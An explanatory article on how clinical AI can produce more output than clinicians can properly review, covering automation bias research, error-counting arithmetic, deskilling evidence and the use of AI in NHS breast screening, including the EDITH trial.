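# Clinical AI systems that outpace the clinicians who review them

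## What does it mean for clinical AI to outpace its reviewers?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a finding, a risk estimate or a recommendation about a particular patient. It may mark a possible bleed on a head scan, estimate the risk of a heart attack or suggest an antibiotic. The software is sometimes wrong, and hospitals usually rely on clinicians to keep patients safe by checking its output. Clinical AI outpaces its reviewers when it produces more outputs than those clinicians can properly check, or kinds of output they cannot check.

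Suppose a radiologist has one hour a day to approve the findings of a program that reads chest X-rays. A proper check takes her three minutes, so her review capacity (the number of AI outputs that the available clinicians can check properly in the time they have) is twenty a day. The program sends her twenty a day in the first month, but then the hospital connects two more clinics and the number rises to eighty. She still has only an hour. She can check twenty properly and leave sixty, spend forty-five seconds on each, or let the queue run into the next day, when another eighty arrive. If she spends forty-five seconds on each, the hospital's records will look as good as they did in the first month, because she will still have signed off every finding.

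### What the software does, and how much of it there is

Some systems only detect abnormalities. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, gives the example of a tool that highlights suspect regions on a head CT scan and estimates the probability of haemorrhage. Triage systems sort patients by urgency or likely cause. One is TriVerity, a blood test that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in 2025. According to BioSpace's *How AI-enabled Software as Medical Devices are Reshaping Regulatory Routes and Medicine*, its algorithm uses the response of a patient's genes to tell bacterial from viral infection when emergency staff suspect sepsis. Other systems recommend a treatment, and a few set a dose or start an intervention themselves. The closer a system comes to acting on its own, the fewer chances there are to catch a mistake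 before it affects the patient. A clinician may still read a wrongly sorted scan later in the day, but when a system gives a wrong dose, the patient has received it before a clinician can step in.

The FDA's public list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, covers products it has authorised for sale in the United States. The agency updated the list on 4 September 2026 (FDA's *CDRH New*, 2026). The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* puts the total at 1,614. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a vendor's guide, gives the same total and puts radiology's share at 76%. The agency issued 331 of these authorisations in 2025, compared with an average of fewer than two a year between 1995 and 2014, according to GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a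 press release on a peer-reviewed study. The study's lead author thinks radiology dominates because it already had digital images, common file standards and systems for sending scans to the people who read them.

The number of authorisations is a poor measure of use because it doesn't show how many hospitals have started using a product or on how many patients. It also leaves out a good deal of software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that a 2016 statute excludes some decision support from the legal definition of a medical device, so that software needs no authorisation. The Medical Futurist adds that, as of September 2026, no device on the list uses generative AI or a large language model. Billing codes are a second, rougher sign of growth. The American Medical Association's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports that the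 panel has accepted 43 codes for AI services, up from one in 2021, in fields that include cardiology, eye care and insulin dosing.

### When the clinician looks

With an assistive system, a clinician must consider the output before anything happens to the patient. With an autonomous system, the output takes effect without a clinician approving that case. The same association's guide to classifying AI for billing, AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, is useful on the ground between them, though its labels differ. It divides what it calls autonomous software into three levels:

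- At Level I the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician or other qualified professional must accept or reject it.
- At Level II the software gives the clinician a reasonable chance to cancel an impending action, for example by sending an alert.
- At Level III the software starts the action itself and carries on unless a clinician intervenes. The clinician reviews how it is doing, typically over many interventions.

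By the definitions above, Level I is assistive, since nothing happens until a clinician decides. Levels II and III are autonomous.

Whether findings need a clinician's approval or go ahead unless she objects matters most when she has too many to review. If a radiologist can review only twenty of eighty findings and each needs her approval, sixty patients wait. If each goes ahead unless she objects, nobody waits, but her silence counts as consent to sixty findings she hasn't examined. Managers notice delays much sooner than unexamined decisions.

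Review can also come afterwards. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which someone studies results in bulk over days or weeks and then recalibrates, retrains or redesigns the system. Bulk review can expose a fault that no single case would reveal, such as a slow loss of accuracy after a hospital replaces its scanners, but the benefit goes to later patients. For some systems it is the only review. No clinician opens the individual file, so clinicians discover a mistake when the patient returns with symptoms, if at all.

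### What counts as an error

Take an invented program and 1,000 invented patients, 20 of whom have the disease.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program flags | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Program clears | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test or reader flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears, here 931 of 980, or 95%. The 49 healthy people whom the program flags are false positives. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, here 18 of 67, or about 27%. So the program is right about roughly 95% of patients, but nearly three in four of its flags are false alarms. This happens because there are so many healthy people that even a small error rate among them produces more false positives than true ones.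 If 100 of the 1,000 had the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 67%. A program that performs well in a specialist clinic, where the disease is more common, can therefore produce mostly false alarms in a screening service.

The table also shows that a reviewer has to open 67 files to weed out the false alarms, but 933 to find the two missed patients. A service that is short of staff will be tempted to have people check only the flagged cases, which leaves the misses unreviewed. It can catch more of the disease by lowering the operating threshold, the score above which the program flags a case, but this adds false alarms to the queue.

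### Four ways to fall behind

Most simply, clinical AI outpaces its reviewers when it produces more outputs than they have time to check. In *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on AI governance, Naito (2026) writes the condition for real review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the reviewer time each needs, and C is the reviewer time available. If the load grows by 30% a year and capacity stays flat, doubling capacity postpones the overrun by only 2.6 years. Naito is writing about patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone may submit, and exempts diagnosis by a fixed medical staff because the hospital controls its own caseload and better-supported reviewers may keep up. That seems right for a department with one program and one output per scan. It is less convincing where a hospital runs several programs on the same scan or monitors patients round the clock, because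 outputs can then multiply while the number of patients stays the same. Naito also calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, so it is better used to compare workload with capacity than to forecast when review will fail.

A reviewer with a short queue may still have too little time before the output takes effect. The FDA takes this seriously when deciding what to regulate. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two of its officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), the agency warns that urgency worsens automation bias because the user has no time to weigh anything else. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one's own judgement or the evidence should have overruled it. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood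 pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it stays under oversight, as do alarms for stroke and sepsis. Hiring more doctors does little to help, because it does not extend the time available to act on an alarm.

More time also helps little when the reviewer cannot inspect the reasoning. One of the four legal conditions for keeping decision support outside device regulation is that the developer intends clinicians to be able to "independently review the basis" of a recommendation. The FDA recommends that developers meet this condition by providing a plain-language account of how they built and tested the algorithm and on what data, along with the relevant facts about the patient, including what remains unknown. A doctor can learn from this account how well the program performs in general, but it may not explain why the program chose a particular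 antibiotic for her patient. If it doesn't, her only real check is to work out the case from scratch and compare answers, which takes about as long as working without the program.

Sometimes a clinician cannot work out the answer from scratch. Faruq and Deoras mention software that estimates the chance of death within 90 days and within a year of a lung transplant. A surgeon can check that the inputs are correct, but she cannot confirm that the risk is 12% rather than 20%. The patient's death or survival will not settle it, since either could happen at either level of risk. Only results from many patients can show whether the estimates are accurate. Similarly, when a program flags a patch of tissue in which a radiologist sees nothing, it may be a false alarm or a cancer too faint for her to see, and looking longer at the same image may not tell her which. More tests might, but they would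 burden the patient. This difficulty grows as programs improve, because the human will be wrong in a larger share of the disagreements and has no way of knowing which ones.

### Counting the errors that get through

A simple formula puts volume, accuracy and review together:

uncaught errors = N × e × (1 − r × d)

N is the number of decisions, e is the share the AI gets wrong, r is the share clinicians review, and d is the chance that a clinician catches an error in a case she reviews. Naito uses nearly the same expression but includes the share reviewed in the chance of detection.

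All the numbers that follow are invented. A service's AI makes 10,000 decisions a year and gets 2% of them wrong, which is 200 errors. Clinicians review every decision (r = 1) and catch 80% of the errors (d = 0.8), so they stop 160 and 40 reach patients.

Now the service grows to 40,000 decisions with the same staff hours, and the AI makes 800 errors. If clinicians review a quarter of the cases as carefully as before, r falls to 0.25. They still stop 160 errors, but 640 pass, 600 more than before. If they instead review all 40,000 in haste and d falls to 0.3, they stop 240 and 560 pass. Quick review stops more errors here only because the value chosen for d is above the break-even point of 0.2. In general, reviewing every case in a quarter of the time is better than reviewing a quarter of the cases carefully if it preserves more than a quarter of the original chance of catching an error.

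The larger service could reduce its uncaught errors by using a more accurate program or by choosing better which cases to review. With a quarter of cases under careful review, the program's error rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.125% to bring uncaught errors back to 40, a sixteenfold improvement to offset a fourfold rise in volume. The figure of 640 uncaught errors assumes that reviewers pick their quarter at random. If some rule could direct them to a quarter of the cases that held half of the errors, 480 would go uncaught. Designs in which the AI decides the easy cases and passes the rest to a clinician depend on such a rule, and they fail when the program is confidently wrong.

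Whether 640 uncaught errors are a scandal depends on what would have happened to the other 30,000 patients. If careful doctors would otherwise have seen those patients, the service has probably got worse. But it may well have improved, even with sixteen times as many errors, if they would otherwise have waited months to be seen.

The formula treats all errors alike, so a missed cancer counts the same as a needless follow-up scan. In the table of 1,000 patients, e would be 5.1% (49 false alarms and 2 misses), and a reviewer who caught every false alarm but neither miss would have a d of 96%. The formula also leaves out the harm a reviewer causes by overturning a correct output.

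Real values for these letters are hard to find. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and the medical literature for every AI device that the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Even a good trial would give d only for the clinicians who took part and the time they had, so a hospital with a longer queue would have to measure its own.

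## Why do clinicians miss an AI system's errors?

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied control rooms, argued that engineers automate a job because they expect a machine to do it better than a person, then ask the person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People do this badly because their attention drifts when almost nothing happens and they lose skills they no longer use. As a result, they are out of practice when they have to handle the hardest cases. Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, but a radiologist who checks a program's findings has much the same job.

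In the formula for uncaught errors, d stood for the chance that a clinician catches an error in a case she reviews. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt gathered the early evidence on what lowers d in *Automation bias* (2012), a systematic review of 74 studies from medicine and other fields. In the studies of clinical decision support that they could pool, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. They distinguished two kinds of error, both of which a conscientious clinician can make: errors of commission, in which the user acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which the user fails to act because the system gave no warning.

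### Rare errors and constant alarms

As an AI system improves, clinicians have less reason to expect it to make an error. Suppose six in every 1,000 screened women have breast cancer and a program flags 90% of the cancers. A reader who looks at 5,000 scans a year will see 30 cancers, including three the program missed. If the program improves to 98%, she will see a cancer it missed about once every 20 months.

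Radiologists miss more cancers when they expect to find few. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped a set of mammograms, half of them with cancer, into radiologists' ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare. They also had radiologists read the set in a separate session. The radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in ordinary work and about 12% in the separate session. Most experiments on AI errors resemble the separate session, because researchers pack many errors into a short sitting. These experiments may therefore overstate how alert reviewers are on a normal working day.

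Too many warnings can cause alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing alerts that builds up when most of them turn out to be false or trivial. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, 12% of its alerts were correct, or about seven false alarms for every true one. A nurse who dismisses every alert from such a system will be right about seven times in eight, and the true alert looks like the false ones. The model also missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, so clinicians could not take the absence of an alert as reassurance.

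Doctors were in the habit of dismissing computer alerts long before machine learning. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Van der Sijs et al., 2006) found that they overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were sensible, which is how the habit forms. A hospital that lowers an AI system's alert threshold to catch more disease may catch less if the extra false alarms lead staff to stop reading the alerts.

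### Accepting a wrong suggestion

Automation bias is harder to see than a dismissed alert, since the clinician looks at the case and still gets it wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Beside each scan was a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten all correct, to build trust, and then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly:

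| Reader's experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted bad advice best, but their accuracy still fell by 37 percentage points. With good advice, the groups performed almost equally well, so a department that looked only at its readers' routine performance would not learn which of them could catch a mistake.

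The size of the effect in practice is uncertain. Sánchez points out that the 30% error rate is far higher than that of real products and that no patient's care depended on the answers. Radiologists may miss fewer errors in practice because they take more care with real patients. They may also miss more, because they trust a program that is nearly always right more than one that is wrong in three cases out of ten. A wrong BI-RADS category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer, since some neighbouring categories lead to similar care.

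Adnan Taib of the University of Nottingham led a newer experiment on cancers that the AI had failed to flag, according to *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, a 2026 AuntMinnieEurope commentary on radiology training. Ten NHS breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while a device tracked their eyes. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI's output and 39% with it.

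The eye tracking suggests this happened because the readers had partly stopped searching. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, they fixated less often on these cases and for less time. Wrong flags on healthy tissue had a much smaller effect on fixation. *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract on the same question, gives an average fixation of 0.54 seconds with the false flag and 0.56 without AI.

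In an accompanying editorial quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the radiologist Paola Clauser noticed the same split. Experienced readers judged false flags well but were misled when the AI wrongly gave a clear result. This makes sense, because a flag gives the reader a particular patch of tissue to examine and reject, whereas a clear result doesn't tell her where to look. It is also a problem for any service that relies on people to find what the AI misses. If these medians held in practice, readers would find 39 of every 100 cancers that the program had missed, compared with 71 without it. The experiment was small, though, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with errors. AI support can still increase the number of cancers found overall, if its correct flags help readers find more additional cancers than its misses cause them to overlook.

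Automation bias also affects real patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites research in which computers misread electrocardiograms as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

Clinicians may be no more swayed by wrong advice from an AI system than by wrong advice from a person. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice but told some that it came from an AI system and others that it came from a human expert. Accuracy fell about equally in both groups. Part of what researchers call automation bias is therefore probably ordinary deference to advice, which can also affect a human colleague who sees the first opinion before giving a second.

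### Why time pressure makes agreement cheap

The radiologist who had to approve eighty chest X-ray findings in an hour had forty-five seconds for each. If she agreed with a finding, she could click and move on. To disagree, she might have to go back through older scans, write down her reasons and perhaps telephone a colleague. If this took five minutes, she would lose the time she needed for nearly seven other findings, so she had a reason to disagree only when she was very sure.

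Gitau (2026) argues in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* that automation bias is most dangerous when the work is hurried and difficult and the system seems authoritative. He finds all these conditions among the specialists who count plasma cells in bone marrow to diagnose multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Hospitals want AI for this work because the specialists are scarce, but that shortage also leaves too little time to check the AI's output. Gitau provides no measurements, but other research supports the link with mental load. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, cite Lyell and Coiera's 2017 systematic review for the finding that mental load makes automation bias worse, though the bias occurs even when people have only one task to do.

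Extra time helps only if people use it to look for signs that the machine is wrong. Recchia and colleagues gave members of the public long answers from GPT-4, a language model, told them it was usually but not always right, and let them check its claims online. The participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Clinicians know far more about their own field than these participants did about the questions, so the result may not apply to clinicians. Still, it suggests that more time alone may not improve a hospital's reviews.

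### Wrong advice from language models

A language model gives its diagnosis in fluent prose, usually with reasons. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of how this advice affects physicians' diagnoses when it is wrong. They set out the protocol in *Trust or Verify?* and reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

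The group given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. For the most likely diagnosis, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%. These averages probably understate how much a wrong recommendation affects a doctor who reads it. Half of the flawed group's cases came with sound advice, and only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

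Every participant had taken the 20-hour training course, so the trial cannot show whether the course helped. Untrained doctors might have done even worse. But the trial does show that doctors can still miss an AI system's errors after the training.

A later trial with a similar design tested warning doctors case by case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, 72 physicians trained in AI worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

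The traffic light was based on the average rating of three other language models, which makes planted errors an easy test. The researchers inserted these errors by hand, so the other models were not particularly likely to make the same ones. When a language model makes its own mistake, models trained on similar text may well repeat it, and the doctor would then see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis. A trial that used the models' natural errors would be a fairer test.

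### Does it matter who goes first?

People who see a figure or an opinion before forming their own tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. The obvious remedy is to have clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested both orders with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its own analysis with the doctor's and criticise both. In one group, doctors saw the AI's diagnosis before giving their own. In the other, they worked alone with ordinary reference sources, pasted their answers into the system and then decided whether to revise them.

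Doctors who saw the AI first scored 85% overall and doctors who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that chance could explain. Doctors without AI scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher.

This result gives only limited support for letting the AI go first, because Everett and colleagues planted no errors. The model alone scored about 90%, so doctors usually gained by staying close to its answers. The trial measured how well they took good advice and gives little evidence of how well they would have caught bad advice. There were signs of harm even here, as scores on the final diagnosis and next steps in the AI-second group fell in 12 cases and rose in 52 after the doctor saw the AI's view. The 75% baseline also came from that group's first answers, so some of the improvement may reflect the chance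 to think again. The paper describes the study as exploratory.

They also found that the model anchored on doctors' answers. Its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 3% of the sampled cases when it analysed the case without seeing her answers, and in 48% when she had already pasted them in, even though its instructions were to analyse the case independently first. A second opinion that copies the first is useless as a check, and the doctor who reads it will probably feel reassured. A hospital that wants two independent judgements has to keep the doctor and the model from seeing each other's answers until both have finished.

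In one experiment, radiologists who gave their own reading before seeing the AI's were hardly protected from its errors, because they could still change their minds. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports on the experiment, in which Pesapane and colleagues planted errors in the AI's recommendations. Radiologists followed the AI in 36.1% of the manipulated cases when they saw its recommendation first. When they gave their own reading first, they revised it towards the error in 33.9%.

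Even so, the order may still matter. The Nottingham readers seem to have missed cancers because false reassurance from the AI led them to cut their search short. A reader who finishes her own search before seeing the AI's output can't cut it short for that reason. Her first answer also stays on file, so if she then drops a correct suspicion, a third person can see that she had it, provided such cases go to arbitration.

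### Do explanations help?

Showing clinicians why an AI model made a prediction may not help them notice when it is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this with 457 US hospital clinicians, who read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Some cases included a model's prediction, sometimes with an image that highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray behind it. Without the model, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A sound model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with the explanation. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with the explanation, and the difference between those two drops was small enough to be chance.

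When Pesapane and colleagues added heatmaps, which colour the regions that most influenced the program, radiologists followed its wrong recommendation in 17.8% of AI-first cases and 17.2% of AI-second cases, about half the earlier rates.

The conflict may depend on how easily the clinician can check the explanation. A radiologist can see at a glance that a heatmap has highlighted a harmless shadow. A hospital doctor who has to weigh an X-ray against a patient's history and blood tests gets much less help from the same heatmap. Sánchez thinks that a language model's fluent diagnosis is hard to check for a similar reason. He also warns that most explanations of this type are approximations computed after the prediction, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output. Heatmaps are also likely to help more with false alarms than with misses, because a program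 that has overlooked a tumour is unlikely to highlight it.

### Clinicians also ignore good advice

Clinicians also often trust AI systems too little. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 76%, only slightly more than the 74% scored by those without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that the physicians wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impressions, but they did not test either explanation.

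Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found something similar among radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Predictions from an AI system did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy on chest X-rays, even though the system was more accurate than most of them. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also treated the predictions as independent evidence, although both assessments were based on the same image and the same features were likely to cause errors in both.

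Other research is more encouraging. RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* describes an eye-tracking study by Gommers and colleagues in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammography examinations, half of them with cancer. With AI, the radiologists detected cancer more accurately overall and spent more time on areas containing real lesions, but their average sensitivity and specificity showed no clear change. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors with and without the chatbot's help. Its researchers take this as evidence against wholesale copying. But they planted no errors, so the trial cannot show whether the doctors would have caught one.

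A doctor who cannot tell good advice from bad can trust an AI system both too much and too little. Suppose a radiologist and a program disagree about whether a patient has a disease in 100 cases, and the program is right in 80. The radiologist makes 20 errors if she always defers to the program and 80 if she never does. Suppose she always defers until a warning about automation bias leads her to stand firm in 10 of the 20 cases where she is right, but also in 30 of the 80 where she is wrong. Her errors rise from 20 to 40. A campaign to make clinicians more sceptical can therefore harm patients even if clinicians catch more of the program's mistakes.

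### Losing the skill to check

Checking requires skill, and Bainbridge expected automation to erode that skill. The best-known clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves. In a 2025 study that Sánchez reviews, Budzyń and colleagues examined records from four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They looked only at colonoscopies that endoscopists had performed without it, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

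Nineteen experienced endoscopists performed these 1,443 procedures. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the software arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. If this drop of six percentage points were real and lasting, endoscopists working without AI would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000.

The study did not randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without the software, so it cannot show that AI caused the fall. Sánchez lists general trends over time, seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as other possible explanations. When the study appeared, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested workload as another. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, had risen from 795 to 1,382, and busier endoscopists may find fewer adenomas. Endoscopists found adenomas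 in 25.3% of the AI-assisted procedures, which is also below the 28.4% from before the software arrived, although randomised trials have found that such software raises detection. This gives some reason to think that something besides lost skill may have lowered detection rates both with and without AI.

Three months is also a short time for experienced specialists to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the software to mark one, which they could perhaps break much faster than they could relearn a lost skill. A better study would randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI for several months, test all of them without it, and retest them later to see whether any loss persisted. Sánchez, whose search ran to August 2026, found no other study that directly measured the loss of skill, so the Polish result has not yet been replicated.

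Clinicians who read mammograms could lose practice more directly, because AI may take over some of their readings. The NHS expects them to interpret at least 5,000 cases a year. A hypothetical service that screens 100,000 women a year with double reading has 200,000 readings to share out, enough for 40 readers at the minimum. In MASAI, a large Swedish trial of AI-supported screening, the reading workload fell by 44%. The same cut would leave this service with 112,000 readings. If it kept all 40 readers, each would get 2,800, which is below the minimum. If it kept 22, each would meet the minimum but would face about 9,000 readings a year if the AI had to be switched off.

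The mix of scans left for people to read also matters. If the program clears the easiest scans, each reader sees more cancers per 100 scans, and the Evans experiment suggests that this would keep her more alert. But trainees also learn from the easy scans, because they have to know how much healthy breasts vary before they can recognise what is abnormal. Double reading lets a reader compare her answer with a colleague's independent one, and she loses some of those comparisons when a program takes over one of the readings. Gitau worries about the same thing in pathology, where specialists who no longer see the full range of cells may become less able to judge the program that sorts them. Services could replace some of the lost practice with sets of old scans whose outcomes they know. These sets can help a reader learn to recognise abnormalities, but they contain far more cancers than a normal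 day's list, so they give her little practice at staying alert when almost every scan is normal.

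## How is AI used in NHS breast screening, and what do people still check?

The NHS first invites women to breast screening between the ages of 50 and 53, then every three years until they turn 71. It invited 2.75 million women in 2024/25, and about 70% attended, according to LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*. Each woman screened has a mammogram, which is an X-ray of the breast, and fewer than one in 100 has cancer.

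Finding more cancers is not always a benefit. An independent review chaired by Sir Michael Marmot concluded that UK screening prevents around 1,300 deaths from breast cancer a year. According to the UK National Screening Committee's *Breast cancer*, the review also found that for each death prevented, about three women are treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. Doctors call this overdiagnosis, and an AI system that found many more harmless cancers would make it worse.

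### Two readers and an arbitrator

Two readers interpret each mammogram, a process called double reading. A reader may be a radiologist, a specially trained radiographer or a breast clinician. If neither finds anything suspicious, the woman gets a normal result and waits three years for her next invitation. If both find something suspicious, the service usually recalls her for further tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, in which one or more other people look at the images and decide.

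Centres apply these rules differently. Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* explains that the second reader knows the first reader's decision at some centres but not at others. Centres also differ in whether they use a single arbitrator or a panel, and in whether they send only disagreements to arbitration or every proposed recall.

If the readers of 10,000 mammograms agree to recall 300 women and disagree about another 200, a centre that arbitrates only disagreements has 200 cases to settle, while one that arbitrates every proposed recall has 500. The choice of which cases to arbitrate matters more when an AI system replaces one of the readers. If the AI and the remaining reader both flag a woman, a centre that arbitrates only disagreements could recall her after only one person has seen her images.

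### The shortage of readers

The NHS carries out around 2.1 million breast screens a year, and two readers check each one, which makes about 4.2 million readings. In February 2025 the president of the Royal College of Radiologists put the NHS's overall shortage of radiologists at 30%, according to the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin*. Her successor, Stephen Harden, expects more than one in five breast radiologists to retire by 2030, LBC reported in November 2026. Their numbers have grown by an average of only 2% over the past five years.

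Demand for other scans adds to the pressure. NDTV reports that Fiona Gilbert, a Cambridge radiologist, estimates that the number of imaging examinations is growing by about 8% a year. Demand for screening depends mainly on how many women are of the right age, but many radiologists who read screening mammograms also have other patients.

NHS England suggests in *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* that AI could free up hundreds of radiologists and other specialists, probably meaning some of their time. If AI did the second reading of every mammogram, and each reading takes two minutes (an assumption), it would save 70,000 hours a year, the work of about 44 full-time staff. Shared among 400 people, that would be three or four hours a week each, less any time they spent on extra arbitration. Harden warned that the technology would not be a quick fix.

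### What AI could do

AI could enter this pathway at several points, and each leaves people with a different amount to check.

| Role of the AI | What a person still sees |
|---|---|
| Second reader, after one human reader | Every mammogram once, and again in arbitration if the AI and the reader disagree |
| Triage to one or two readers | Every mammogram at least once, and those with high scores twice |
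| Extra check after two human readings | Every mammogram twice, plus another look at any that the AI flags after both readers cleared it |
| On-screen aid that marks suspicious areas | Every mammogram as often as before, but with the AI's marks in view |
| Clearing very low-risk mammograms by itself | Only the mammograms that the AI does not clear |
| Replacing arbitration | Every mammogram twice, with no human review of disagreements |

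Most of these roles appear in *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2021), which the government has withdrawn in favour of a later evidence review. The guidance is still useful for explaining why an AI system should not be judged on accuracy alone. Readers may behave differently once AI has removed the easiest images, and they may change what they flag if they know that AI will be used to settle disagreements. For systems that work with readers, the guidance therefore asked for evidence from real screening as well as from test sets. It also recommended confirming that a system remains effective before moving staff to other work, since the NHS might not be able to rebuild the lost capacity.

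### Research and routine care

In routine care, two people still read each mammogram. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers and the NHS on screening, has not recommended AI for this work. A review it commissioned found the evidence "insufficient in quality and quantity" in 2021, according to its *Use of AI in breast cancer screening*. The exploratory review was meant to prepare the committee for a formal proposal to change the programme. The committee's published position was the same in August 2026, although it had estimated that its next review of breast screening would finish in 2025 or 2026.

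In 2023 the committee sponsored a call for a study of AI in working screening services, partly to learn how staff would interact with it (UK National Screening Committee's *UK NSC sponsors new research into use of AI in breast screening* (2023)). It also helped to establish EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), which is now the main NHS trial. Earlier NHS research includes GEMINI, a study of AI in several screening workflows, and two studies of Google's software published in March 2026.

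### The EDITH trial

EDITH is a randomised trial planned to include about 660,000 women at around 30 centres. The University of Warwick and Cambridge University Hospitals sponsor it, and the National Institute for Health and Care Research funds it. Recruitment began in Cambridge on 23 November 2026, more than six months later than planned in the trial's public registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025). The registration lists 21 centres, all in England, but the trial team also plans to include centres in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

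Reports differ on the trial's cost and the number of AI systems because they date from different times. In February 2025, the Department of Health and Social Care's *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* (2025) put the cost at £11 million, and the BBC reported five systems. At the launch in November 2026, NHS England put the cost at £10 million, and Sian Taylor-Phillips, who leads the trial with Gilbert, said her team had tested four systems. The later figures are better to use, though the reason for the changes is unclear.

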